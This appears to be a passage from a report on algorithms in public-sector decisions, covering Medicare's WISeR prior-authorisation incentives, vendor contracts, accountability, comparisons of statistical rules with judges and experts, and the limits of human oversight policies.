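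For *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*, Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) studied this division of work at a child-welfare agency in the American Midwest that served about 900 families. Over eight months, they attended 55 meetings and interviewed 20 people. Staff used four algorithms daily, for tasks such as finding stable homes for children and assessing the risk of sex trafficking. The researchers found that the tools could support caseworkers' judgement if the agency's procedures also supported it, but could damage it when the agency relied on them too heavily to serve those procedures. They also note earlier findings that child-welfare workers resent tools that ignore an agency's limited resources. For example, a caseworker knows that no suitable foster home is free this week, but a model that predicts which placement would last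 longest may not take that into account. Because the study covers one agency, it is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often problems occur.

The fifth row of the table probably gets the least attention. Suppose the invented agency flags every claim that scores above a fixed cut-off, which gives examiners 5,000 claims to review. The engineers then retrain the model on newer records, scores rise slightly, and the number of flagged claims grows to 6,500. Examiners now have 46 minutes for each review instead of an hour. Nobody decided that they should read claimants' papers less carefully, and the approved cut-off hasn't changed.

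### When maintenance becomes policy

The Social Security Administration, which pays disability benefits in the United States, requires its examiners to use a program called eCAT when they first decide a claim. eCAT takes examiners through a five-step test set by regulation and produces a written explanation, which judges read if the claimant appeals. It does not make predictions. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) reports that the agency reconfigured eCAT so that examiners could not use one rule, number 204.00, to direct a decision. The agency announced this in an internal message and did not change the regulation.

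The Social Security Administration's staff manual (2024) explains that a rule can "direct" a decision, meaning settle it, only if the claimant's remaining capacity for work, age, education and experience all meet the rule's criteria. Otherwise the examiner uses the rule as a framework and has to weigh the case. Two examples in the Social Security Administration's *Using Rule 204.00 as a Framework for a Determination* (2024) show how much then depends on the examiner's judgment. The examiner applies rule 204.00 in both, but a 35-year-old former dishwasher who needed constant prompting counts as disabled, while a 30-year-old shop clerk who became too anxious to serve the public after a robbery, but can still work alongside colleagues, does not.

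According to the same page, rule 204.00 "cannot direct a determination". Talbert treats the change to eCAT as an adjustment to how the legal standard works. But if the manual already contained that instruction, the engineers only made examiners follow it, and the case is weak evidence of hidden policy-making. It does illustrate Talbert's more general worry. An examiner who misused the rule before the change left the mistake in the file, where a judge could find it. If engineers made a similar change that blocked a lawful line of reasoning, by accident or on purpose, the file would contain no trace of that reasoning, and the judge would have no reason to ask why it was missing.

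Talbert's other case went further. Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which detains people whom the United States may deport, uses a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment to recommend what should happen to them. According to Talbert, the agency used a system setting, rather than formal rule-making, to remove "release" from the tool's possible recommendations, even for the low-risk people who could get it before. He cites a study that estimated that this halved releases, which would mean that officers still released some people without the tool's support. An agency can therefore change policy a great deal without changing the prediction target, the records or the model.

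Talbert proposes that a change to a system should go through public notice and comment if three conditions hold: officials must use the system in decisions about benefits, liberty or similar interests, the design limits lawful lines of reasoning across cases, and the result becomes part of the record that courts review. He wants agencies to disclose the design features that structure decisions, but not their source code. The test suits software like eCAT, which guides an official's reasoning, better than it suits predictive systems. If the invented agency lowers its cut-off and sends 3,000 more people's claims to review, it changes how those people are treated without blocking any line of reasoning. For predictive systems, the number of people whose treatment changes is probably a better trigger for public scrutiny than the number of arguments the software leaves out.

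### Buying a system from a vendor

Agencies often buy a system instead of building one, so the engineers work for a company, which may treat the system's features, weights and training data as trade secrets. *The Algorithm Said No*, a column in the opinion outlet *The Contrarian*, claims that the logic of automated benefit systems is usually secret in this way. The column gives no count, but secrecy is common enough to obstruct research, as Lighthouse Reports found when it asked cities for their code.

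Secrecy is most harmful when it keeps even the agency from learning how its own model treats claimants. The agency then cannot fill in the last column of the table, and it depends on the vendor to explain any complaint. It can avoid much of this without seeing the code. The vendor could give it a sealed copy of the model so that it can repeat the reporters' tests from Rotterdam. The agency can also insist on approving the target, being told of every update, and keeping the scores and outcomes after the contract ends. These terms are easiest to get before signing, when the vendor still wants the sale.

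A contract can also settle policy directly. A company that promises to find a certain sum in overpayments has a reason to choose amounts of money as the target. If the agency pays for each flag, the company gains from a lower cut-off. If the company charges for every change to the software, the agency will hesitate to add an exception for bankrupt employers. Purchasing staff often negotiate these terms, and they may not realise that they are deciding how the agency treats claimants.

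### Paying for refusals under WISeR

In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, began an unusually clear test of payment terms called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). In six states, doctors who want to give certain treatments to patients in traditional Medicare must either ask for approval in advance or have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays. The treatments include spinal injections for pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. The programme should run until the end of 2031.

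CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) divides the work among several parties. Existing law and coverage policies determine what Medicare pays for. A technology company in each state judges whether a request meets those criteria. Medicare's regional claims contractors pass requests on, formally deny claims and handle appeals. A clinician must review every refusal, but the company's software may approve a request by itself. The companies' tools are proprietary, so it is unclear how much they predict from past cases. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* describes the tools as checking paperwork against Medicare's rules. Whether or not the software is predictive, WISeR's contracts are a useful example of how to divide the work.

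CMS announced the programme in an official notice, *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025), but the request for applications left the final list of first-year treatments to the agreement each company would sign. Those agreements became public after the digital-rights group EFF sued for the programme's records. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in May that the launch document "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. The office also found that CMS should have submitted the document to Congress first.

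The companies receive a share of the spending that their refusals avert, as much as 20% according to EFF. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* bases the payment for a request refused in advance on the average amount Medicare spends on the treatment in that region, then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for the company's accuracy and speed. A company gets at most one payment per patient for a given treatment, and none if the refusal is reversed on resubmission or appeal. It also bears the cost of every further review.

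An invented example shows how these terms work on a request that ought to succeed. Say the treatment costs $2,000, the company's rate is 20% and each review costs it $40. If the company approves the request, it spends $40 and earns nothing. If it refuses and the refusal stands, it earns $400. Let x be the share of such wrong refusals that are reversed, each after one more review. Refusing then brings in, compared with approving,

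$400 × (1 − x) − $40 × x.

This is positive unless x is above about 91%. So even if nine in ten wrongly refused patients eventually won, the company would make slightly more by refusing than by approving. (The sum leaves out the discount and the adjustment for quality.)

CMS guards against this by auditing decisions. A low quality score also reduces the company's other payments, so one bad audit could cost it more than it earns from many wrong refusals. A company that performs badly can lose its place in the programme. A clinician must also sign each refusal, though critics quoted by TechTarget doubt that busy clinicians will disagree with the software often enough. Doctors have a financial incentive too, since traditional Medicare pays them for each treatment they give, including useless ones.

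The audits are the most important safeguard because appeals have the problem of selective labels. If a patient with a good case gives up, the company keeps its payment and the records look the same as if the refusal had been right. Only an audit of uncontested refusals can tell the two apart. Another quality measure, CMS's planned survey of doctors and patients about each company, is also open to doubt, because the request for applications allows for the company to run the survey itself, and the results help determine its pay.

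CMS also relies on approvals to reduce the burden. It was considering exempting doctors whose requests succeed at least 90% of the time. *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, from the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, reports that federal and company officials estimated that 62% of requests in Texas succeeded on the first try. The company there, Cohere Health, says it uses its technology only to automate approvals and never to deny care. Even if that is true, software that approves the easy requests also selects the ones a clinician may refuse, much as the invented agency's score selects the claims that examiners review.

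### What WISeR has done so far

The best evidence on WISeR's effects comes from a research letter by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, which compared the six states with the rest of the country before the launch and in the first six months after it. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that spinal injections fell by 15.0% and the other treatments by 19.5%, relative to earlier levels. According to TechTarget, use of treatments that needed no approval did not change significantly. This makes it more likely that WISeR caused the fall.

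Neprash says that nobody can yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Some of it may only have been delayed. Hanson describes a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State, where procedures that used to be completed in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved. *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma, said he had driven ten hours in total to get one injection. A company paid from averted spending earns nothing from delay itself, but the data for those months don't show why treatments fell.

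Refusal rates vary widely between companies. EFF found in the released records that two companies had refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix Health in Washington, had refused more than it approved. An incentive to refuse could explain this, but so could incomplete paperwork in a new system or many requests for wasteful care. It would help to compare companies by the share of refused requests that an independent clinician would have approved.

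The savings may be modest in any case. *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*, by the American health-policy research group KFF, finds that skin substitutes account for the vast majority of spending on the selected treatments, and that their costs grew largely because prices rose. Refusing requests does not directly affect prices, and CMS has separately changed what it pays for skin substitutes. As with the British department that overlooked benefits in its own records, the larger saving may not require anyone to judge individual claims.

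### Where the blame goes

When a system harms someone, each person involved may have done only what the job required. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. In the invented agency, the engineers fitted the model to the target a manager had approved, the manager set the cut-off to suit the staffing budget, and the vendor met its contract. A claimant who wrongly lost a month's payment can't find one person who chose that result. Goldsmith and Yang, who are generally hopeful about these tools, also list this fragmented responsibility as a risk.

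Blame can also fall on the nearest person instead of disappearing. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studied automation in aircraft and cars, named this the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. In an automated system, the human operator may absorb the blame and protect the system and its makers, even though she had little control over the system. The invented examiner with six minutes for each claim could easily be blamed in this way. Her name is on the decision, and an inquiry would find that she had the power to clear the claim, but it might not find that her handbook discouraged her from using that power.

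Both patterns are visible in WISeR. If a company refuses a treatment, the request for applications makes the patient's own doctor give the patient written notice that Medicare will probably not pay, so the person who asked for the treatment delivers the refusal. When CMS told Zyter, the company in Arizona, that it had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients, Zyter replied that the problems "were technical in nature" and had not affected clinical review. A patient waiting for a letter would hardly have noticed the difference. Genzeon, in New Jersey, by contrast, took "full responsibility" for a backlog of 459 cases, some of them 23 days old. (Both replies are in the letters that Hanson describes.)

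Genzeon's agreement required an initial decision within three days, so CMS could count late decisions and it was clear who was responsible for them. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026) describes a formal action against Virtix that also resulted from lateness, in which CMS demanded a plan to correct missed 72-hour deadlines. CMS had questioned the company's pattern of refusals as early as March, but doubtful refusals are much harder to count than late ones. An agency that wants to assign responsibility for wrong decisions as well as late ones needs to name in advance who answers for each choice in the table and what evidence would show that the choice was bad.

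### The case for central design

A good argument for a central system is that when a thousand officials each apply a rule in their own way, nobody can see or correct the resulting policy. Goldsmith and Yang point out that auditors find it harder to hold officials to a common standard the more those officials tailor decisions to particular cases. A central system applies one rule, which an auditor can test and an engineer can repair for everyone at once. Goldsmith and Yang also expect such systems to take over routine work and leave officials more time for difficult cases. Their paper is mostly conceptual, so these are possibilities more than findings.

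The eCAT change and the American hospital tool that used costs as a stand-in for need both fit the argument well. If examiners were misusing rule 204.00, the agency stopped all of them with one change to eCAT, whereas training would have reached only some. In the hospital case, changing the tool's target probably did more than any course for doctors could have.

Uniformity also makes mistakes spread faster. Suppose 50 examiners in the invented agency each decide 2,000 claims a year. If one examiner misreads a rule that applies to every claim, she makes 10,000 wrong decisions in five years if nobody notices. If an engineer codes the same misreading into the system, it makes that many in about five weeks. The system does less harm than the examiner only if somebody finds the fault within those five weeks. If half the examiners share the misreading, however, they make 50,000 wrong decisions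 a year, and the agency has to correct 25 people instead of one program.

How quickly someone finds a fault in a central design depends on who can inspect it, and so far few people have often been able to. In the hospital case, researchers had the scores and the patients' health records. CMS saw the late decisions in WISeR within weeks because it had the companies' data, but the public saw its letters only in October, after a lawsuit.

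An agency also needs a reason to correct its errors. Dedyaev argues that agencies drift towards control because savings and detected violations are easy to count within a budget year, while prevented crises are not. He contrasts a Los Angeles County programme, which uses predictions to offer help to people at risk of homelessness, with Michigan's unemployment fraud system. One administrative decision started the Michigan system, and nine years of litigation and a $20 million settlement only partly undid it. The county bears the cost of a wrong flag in Los Angeles, because it helps somebody who would have managed alone, whereas in Michigan the people wrongly accused bore the cost. Dedyaev covers only six cases and selected systems with eventful histories, so he cannot establish how common this drift is, but an agency can decide who pays for errors. If the invented agency stops payments during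 a review, a wrong flag saves it money until the review ends. If it keeps paying, a wrong flag costs it €50 in staff time and brings in nothing, which gives the agency a reason to reduce wrong flags.

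## Comparing the model with the officials it would replace

Suppose an agency's examiners choose 1,000 claims a year by hand, and 12% of those claims prove wrong. A model flags 5,000 claims, of which 10% prove wrong. These rates can't be compared directly because the examiners picked a fifth as many claims, presumably the most suspicious ones. If the model's 1,000 highest-scoring claims contain 200 errors, the model outperforms the examiners, who found 120 errors in the same number of claims.

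The 10% describes the model alone, not its advantage over officials. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions that sales material tends to merge: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than officials do, and whether officials decide better once they have it. A tool can predict well without predicting better than officials, because they may already be good at the task.

### What a fair comparison needs

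A fair comparison requires the model and the officials to decide the same cases and act on the same number of them. A judge who jails half of all defendants will see fewer missed hearings than one who jails a tenth, because fewer defendants are free to miss them. Researchers therefore compare a model with judges at the same release rate.

For the comparison to be fair, the officials must also have been trying to achieve what the model is built to achieve. An examiner may think a claim probably contains an error but leave it alone because the claimant is dying. If the engineers count that as a failed prediction, they treat mercy as poor judgement. Economists call this the omitted payoff problem, and it is worst in decisions with several purposes. A criminal sentence, for example, is meant to punish and deter as well as to prevent reoffending.

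The comparison also needs outcomes for people whom the officials treated differently than the model would have, such as defendants whom a judge jailed and the model would have released. The records lack these outcomes, a problem known as selective labels, and some published comparisons only list the gap as a limitation.

### Seventy years of contests

Burgess made an early comparison of this kind in 1928, using the parole score described at the start of this report. Two prison psychiatrists had classified men who came before the Illinois parole board as likely to violate parole, unlikely to, or uncertain. Recht gives the results for 1,000 men.

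| | Correct among men expected to succeed | Correct among men expected to violate |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's score | 86% | 51% |

The score did at least as well as either psychiatrist in both columns. The comparison is rough because the psychiatrists' percentages leave out the men they called uncertain, while the score's percentages include everyone. Those men were presumably the hardest to predict, so the table probably understates the score's advantage.

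Meehl went on collecting such studies after his 1954 book, and wrote in 1986 that no other controversy in social science had so many different studies with results favoring the same side. Two groups of psychologists later pooled the evidence, William Grove and colleagues in 2000 and Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues in 2006. Grove's group counted a method as better if its accuracy was at least about five percentage points higher.

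| Review | Predictions compared | Rule better | About equal | Expert better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and colleagues | 136 | 46% | 48% | Under 6% |
| Ægisdóttir and colleagues | 48 | 52% | 38% | 10% |

Statistical rules seldom predict less accurately than experts. The common summary that "statistics beat experts" is too strong, because in nearly half of Grove's comparisons there was hardly any difference. When the rules did do better in Grove's data, the margin was more often wide than narrow. A rule that only matches the expert can still be the better choice if it is much cheaper, though an official who interviews a claimant may also be doing useful things that these comparisons don't measure.

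### Why averages favour the rule

Recht argues that the rules win Meehl's contests almost by definition. In these contests, the question has a short list of possible answers, the expert and the rule get the same recorded data, and the judge looks only at average performance over many cases.

Let x be a set of recorded features, n the number of people who have them out of N people in all, and q the share of those people in whom the outcome occurs. A forecaster gives everyone with features x the same probability p. If S(p, 1) is the penalty when the outcome occurs and S(p, 0) the penalty when it doesn't, the average penalty is

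Σ (n / N) × [q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)],

with the sum running over all sets of features. The only fact about the people inside the brackets is q, so the best forecast depends on q and the chosen penalty and on nothing else. Take the Brier score, which is the squared gap between forecast and outcome. The bracket becomes q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p = q. The best forecast for a group is therefore the group's own rate, and that is what a statistical rule estimates. Recht's name for this is "metrical determinism", because choosing the measure has already determined the best method.

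The argument need not hold for an expert who uses facts outside the record. Suppose 100 of the invented agency's claims have identical recorded features and 10 are wrong. The rule gives each a 10% probability of being wrong, and its average Brier score is 0.09. An examiner picks out 20 claims that look odd to her, gives each 50%, and gives the other 80 zero. She beats the rule only if her 20 claims contain at least seven of the errors. With nine she scores 0.06, but with two, the number expected by chance, she scores 0.13.

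Meehl accepted that experts sometimes see such things. In his example, a table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg, which only a person would notice. Meehl proposed counting how often experts are right when they claim to have found an exception. An agency can do this cheaply by having examiners mark the flagged claims they believe are in order, reviewing those claims anyway, and counting how often the examiners were right.

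Recht's proof concerns the best possible rule, chosen after the outcomes are known. A real rule has to estimate q from old cases, and in 6% to 10% of the pooled comparisons it predicted less accurately than people did. Recht warns that rules become less reliable as populations change, and that some medical risk scores stay in use for decades although they lose their value within years. The proof also doesn't apply to open-ended questions, such as what help a family needs.

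His deeper objection is to the scoring itself. The person affected cares more about her own case than about the average, and a doctor or judge may consider benefits that no one has quantified. But a public agency can't reject averages altogether, because it has no other way to learn whether its examiners' hunches are any good. It can at least refuse a measure that omits most of what the decision is meant to achieve.

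### How accurate the courts' tools are

Researchers usually report the accuracy of risk tools as an AUC, the measure used for Wisconsin's dropout scores. Suppose a tool gave scores of 0.6 and 0.3 to two defendants who later missed a hearing, and 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 to three who appeared. Pairing each absentee with each person who appeared makes six pairs. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the absentee had the higher score, which here is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

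| Tools | AUC |
|---|---|
| Six pretrial tools | 0.64 to 0.73 |
| Nine sentencing tools, all studies | 0.42 to 0.82 |
| Nine sentencing tools, studies of more than 500 people | 0.57 to 0.75 |
| Twelve machine-learning models of reoffending | 0.69 to 0.78, average 0.74 |

The first three rows come from systematic reviews that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, and the last from a review cited in *Predicting criminal offence in adolescents who exhibit antisocial behaviour*. The best result for a pretrial tool is 0.73, which means it puts about 27 of every 100 pairs in the wrong order. The machine-learning models appear slightly better, but the rows cover different people and outcomes, and direct comparisons of the methods have given mixed results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that complex models gain most from pictures, sound and text, whereas courts mostly record a few simple facts such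 as age and past offences. The adolescent study's own machine-learning models reached 0.85 on young people from a trial of a therapy for antisocial behaviour, so scores higher than those in the table are possible.

A high AUC in one place doesn't guarantee a high AUC elsewhere. Liu and colleagues describe the Epic Sepsis Model, which many hospitals use to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospitalized patients. An agency that buys a tool needs to test it on its own cases, whatever results the vendor reports.

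An AUC also cannot show whether a tool beats judges, because judges make decisions without giving scores. One way around this is to ask people for explicit predictions. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes how Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people online, showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants, and asked who would reoffend within two years. Participants were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%. Neither result is impressive, since in ProPublica's data, predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right for 49% of the Black defendants and 61% of the white ones.

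The near-tie with COMPAS embarrassed the tool's defenders, but it is weak evidence about how well judges predict. Participants learned after each answer whether they were right, which judges seldom do, and according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, people predicted considerably worse in studies without this feedback. The descriptions also set out only the relevant facts clearly, while a judge has to extract them from police reports, lawyers' arguments and a defendant's manner.

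### Bail in New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the most ambitious comparison with real judges. It uses New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013, including about 758,000 cases in which a judge had to decide on release before trial. Bail decisions suit this comparison because the law required these judges to consider only a narrow set of risks, which limits the omitted payoff problem. The main outcome was failure to appear in court, though accounts of the study often call it crime, which is usually too strong a word for a missed hearing.

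They trained a model using gradient boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The model used only information that judges had at the hearing. To deal with selective labels, they used the differences in leniency between judges, as described earlier.

In an invented example, two judges each hear 1,000 similar cases. The lenient one releases 900 defendants, and 135 of them miss a hearing. The strict one releases 800, and 112 miss one, so her 100 extra detentions prevented 23 missed hearings. The model starts with the lenient judge's 900 and detains the 100 with the highest scores. If 40 of those 100 missed a hearing, 95 of the remaining 800 did too, compared with 112 of the strict judge's 800. All the outcomes are known because everyone in this calculation was released. The method does not work for defendants whom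 even the most lenient judges jailed. For them, Kleinberg and colleagues had to make assumptions about facts that the judges saw but the database lacks, and they tried several.

In simulations, the model could cut missed hearings by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no more missed hearings. A city could not have both in full. For a rough sense of scale, in a slightly smaller sample of the same cases, judges jailed 280 of every 1,000 defendants, and about 109 of the 720 they released missed a hearing. The model could reduce the 109 to about 82, or the 280 to about 163. It also reduced racial disparities in the simulations, but the dispute over COMPAS showed that a gap can shrink by one measure and remain by another.

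Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% at nearly the same rate as those with a risk of 48%. Stricter judges jailed extra people from all levels of risk instead of working down from the riskiest. The current charge seemed to mislead judges, who tended to release high-risk people accused of minor offences and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the accusation was serious.

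A second model, trained to imitate the judges' decisions, also did better than the judges. It had learned their habits, including the bad ones, but applied them the same way every time. So at least part of the judges' disadvantage came from inconsistency, the noise term ε in the formulas at the start of this report.

### Which judges make mistakes

A defender of the judges can reply that they knew things the database didn't, or had good reasons to be lenient with some defendants. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) allows for both possibilities. It counts a judge as systematically mistaken only if no preferences about certain recorded facts, such as race and age, combined with any private information about risk, could justify the judge's choices.

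Invented numbers can illustrate their test. Suppose the most lenient judges jail 10% of low-risk defendants of one race and age group, and another 4% are released and miss a hearing. Even if everyone they jailed would have missed one, at most 14% of the group would miss a hearing if all were released. A stricter judge sees similar defendants and jails 30%, and another 3% are released and miss a hearing. So at most 11% of her low-risk defendants were jailed and would have missed a hearing, which is 11/30, or 37%, of those she jailed. If she also releases high-risk defendants of the same race and age, and half of them miss their hearings, she could have had fewer missed hearings by jailing some of them in place of low-risk defendants. Strictness or leniency towards that race and age group cannot explain both choices, and neither can a clue about risk that she noticed in court.

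Rambachan and Ludwig applied the test to the 25 busiest judges, who had heard 243,118 of the cases. At least 20% failed after a correction for testing many judges at once, and at least 32% failed under other assumptions about preferences. When the outcome was either a missed hearing or a new arrest, at least 64% failed. The judges who failed reacted too little to differences in risk. Their clearest mistakes all concerned the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk or the fifth with the highest, and most involved Black defendants. Every judge passed on defendants in the middle of the risk range.

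The 20% is a minimum, because the test is forgiving enough that a judge can pass it and still predict badly. But the test can also be too harsh in one respect. If a judge releases a high-risk mother because jail would leave her children alone, and the file doesn't mention the children, the test counts the release as a mistake.

Rambachan and Ludwig then simulated a statistical rule in place of the mistaken judges. Their summary says that the rule does at least as well, but the detailed results are less kind. When they gave an unnecessary detention a value from 0.3 to 0.8 on their scale of social costs, the rule brought no improvement or made the worst-case result lower than under the judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a 2024 study of the same data by Rambachan alone found an improvement when a model replaced judges only where they make systematic mistakes. When the model replaced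 all the judges' decisions, the result depended on which policy preferences he assumed. This suggests a model that speaks up about defendants at the two extremes and leaves the middle to judges, which is a much smaller role than headlines about a 41.9% fall in jailing might imply. (Ludwig also co-wrote the 2018 study, so this is a qualification by one of its authors rather than an attack from outside.)

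### From a simulation to a courtroom

No New York judge followed either model. The simulations assume that a court would adopt every recommendation, but judges can ignore them. They also assume that defendants would behave the same under the new policy. If people learned that a minor charge no longer made release likely, or if the court had far more released people to supervise, past outcomes might not predict new ones well. The cases also predate New York's 2019 change to its bail law, and Rambachan and Ludwig leave open whether their findings still apply.

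The results also come from models that researchers built for the purpose from several hundred thousand local cases. A typical court uses a much simpler tool that other people designed, such as the Public Safety Assessment. The two kinds of tool may differ less in raw accuracy than one would expect. Rambachan and Ludwig's model had an AUC of about 0.69, in the middle of the range for ordinary pretrial tools, though figures from different populations are hard to compare. A model with that score can still beat judges who react too little to risk, but a court has to test its own tool to know whether it beats its own judges.

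The few studies that compare predictive tools with judges disagree. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* summarises work by the economists Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang on an American city that used a risk tool from 2016 to 2020. A small fraction of judges outperformed the tool, and most did not. The judges could see the tool's scores and sometimes rejected its advice, so the study doesn't show how they would have done without it. A trial in Wisconsin, by contrast, found that the Public Safety Assessment made more errors than judges deciding without it. For sentencing, Stevenson and Doleac estimated that following a Virginia tool's advice would have meant shorter sentences and fewer people in prison, with slightly more reoffending. They assumed that prisoners, if released, would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score.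 That may well be too optimistic, because judges had some reason to lock the prisoners up.

### Arbitrary officials and repeated errors

Much of the case for a model rests on how inconsistent officials are. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that decisions in asylum and immigration cases vary enormously between judges, even though cases are assigned at random. Some judges seem to let one decision influence the next, as if a refusal were due after several approvals. Officials also use less information than they think they do. In one bail experiment, a rule with only two factors described the decisions of 75.5% of participants better than any alternative.

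Some of this variation reflects judges' values rather than errors in prediction. A lenient judge may accept more missed hearings in order to jail fewer people who would have come to court, and a strict judge may do the reverse. But a defendant whose liberty depends on which judge is on duty has a fair complaint whether the variation comes from values or from errors.

A single model would remove that complaint and create another. Kathleen Creel, a philosopher, and Deborah Hellman, a legal scholar, have argued that an arbitrary rule does more serious harm when many institutions share it, because it shuts out the same people everywhere. The invented agency can have this problem on its own. Suppose the same 100,000 people claim every year and nothing in their files changes. If examiners pick 5,000 claims a year more or less at random, about 23% of claimants are reviewed at least once in five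 years, and hardly anyone is reviewed all five times. If the model picks them, all 25,000 reviews over the five years fall on the same 5,000 people, including about 4,500 whose claims were in order all along.

Whether repeated errors about the same person are worse than errors spread across many people depends on how much a review harms the claimant. Five short phone calls are a nuisance, but five suspensions of payment could ruin a family. Variation between officials also gives people second chances, since a person refused by one office may succeed at the next. The agency can keep the model's better predictions and restore some of these chances by exempting anyone who has recently passed a review, or by choosing at random among claims with similar scores. A shared model needs such rules more than a group of inconsistent examiners does, because it can make the same error about the same person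 every year.

### Which decisions have been compared

The evidence is by far the best for bail, because missed hearings are fairly easy to record, the legal question is narrow, and courts assign cases to judges at random. There is some evidence for sentencing and parole, but it relies on weaker methods or much older data. The meta-analyses cover many kinds of expert prediction, but a benefits agency can't use them to determine how its own examiners would compare with a model.

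Rotterdam and the British department compared their benefits models with random selection, not with caseworkers choosing from the same files, so the results described earlier do not show whether the models choose better than caseworkers would. A comparison with caseworkers would be even harder in child welfare, because an agency learns little about families it never investigates and visits are often meant to change what happens next.

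A benefits agency could get the missing evidence more easily than a court can, because it can find out whether a claim was wrong by reviewing it, while a court would have to release a defendant to see what happens. The invented agency could give half of its 5,000 reviews to claims chosen by examiners and half to claims chosen by the model, drawing both from comparable pools and not telling the reviewers which are which. If the examiners' 2,500 claims contained 200 errors and the model's contained 250, chance alone would seldom produce a difference that large. The agency would know within a year which method finds more errors, without doing any extra reviews.

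## Leaving the last word to an official

Most public bodies have the model advise and an official decide, and they present the official as the safeguard against the model's mistakes. How well this works depends on which recommendations the officials reject. Separate accuracy figures for the model and the officials do not show this.

With the better of its two models, the invented agency flags 5,000 claims, of which 1,200 are wrong and 3,800 are in order. If it stops payment automatically on all of them, it loses €320,000 a year. Suppose an examiner must now confirm every stop, at €50 a review. Let s be the share of wrong flags that examiners clear, and m the share of right flags that they clear by mistake. The yearly result is

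1,200 × €1,000 × (1 − m) − 3,800 × €400 × (1 − s) − 5,000 × €50.

| What the examiners do | Wrong flags cleared | Right flags cleared | All flags cleared | Yearly result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (automatic stops) | 0% | 0% | 0% | −€320,000 |
| Confirm every flag | 0% | 0% | 0% | −€570,000 |
| Clear 30% at random | 30% | 30% | 30% | −€474,000 |
| Clear 56% at random | 56% | 56% | 56% | −€391,000 |
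| Clear mostly wrong flags | 70% | 10% | 56% | +€374,000 |

If examiners confirm every flag, the agency is worse off than with no examiners, because it pays for 5,000 reviews and still stops every flagged payment. Clearing flags at random does slightly better, but only because the average stop in this example does more harm than good. The last two rows have the same override rate, but their results differ by €765,000. Examiners who mistakenly clear 10% of correct flags must also clear about 45% of wrong ones before the agency does better than it would by stopping no payments.

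### A duty that people may be unable to perform

Many governments allow models to be used in serious decisions only if an official is involved. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings that call for this involvement, and sorted them by what they demand. He found them through searches and news stories, so the counts describe only his collection.

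| What the policy demands | Number | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| No decision by automated means alone | 20 | An official who approves everything satisfies it |
| An official free to depart from the system | 14 | People tend to depart from it in the wrong cases |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | No policy defines it, and its usual ingredients have not improved decisions |

The policies that ask for meaningful involvement suggest that officials should have the authority to disagree with the system, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information. Green replies that judges already have this authority and often use it badly. In experiments, explanations of a model's output have led people to trust it more even when it was wrong, and in one case even when the explanation had nothing to do with how the model worked. In another experiment, people who could see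 how a model worked became worse at spotting its errors. Telling people to consider everything doesn't stop them from giving extra weight to whatever the score emphasises.

He also sees a contradiction in adopting a model because it predicts better than an agency's staff, then asking the same staff to catch its bad predictions, which is harder than making a prediction. The Wisconsin Supreme Court came close to this contradiction in 2016, when it let judges use COMPAS in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a court has no reason to buy scores that never change a sentence. If they do change some sentences, the court needs to know whether the changes are for the better, even if judges are free to ignore the scores.

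Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting a model, an agency would have to explain in writing why a model suits the decision, how much individual judgement the decision needs, and how far tests justify trusting the model. If officials are to oversee the model, the agency would also have to show through experiments, first with lay people and then with its own staff, that people decide better with it than without it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, does something similar for surveillance technology, which city departments may use only after the council has discussed their report in public and voted.

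His proposal sometimes favours limiting human involvement. Where a decision needs little discretion and a model has passed rigorous tests, he would rely mostly on the model, because human interference could make the results worse.

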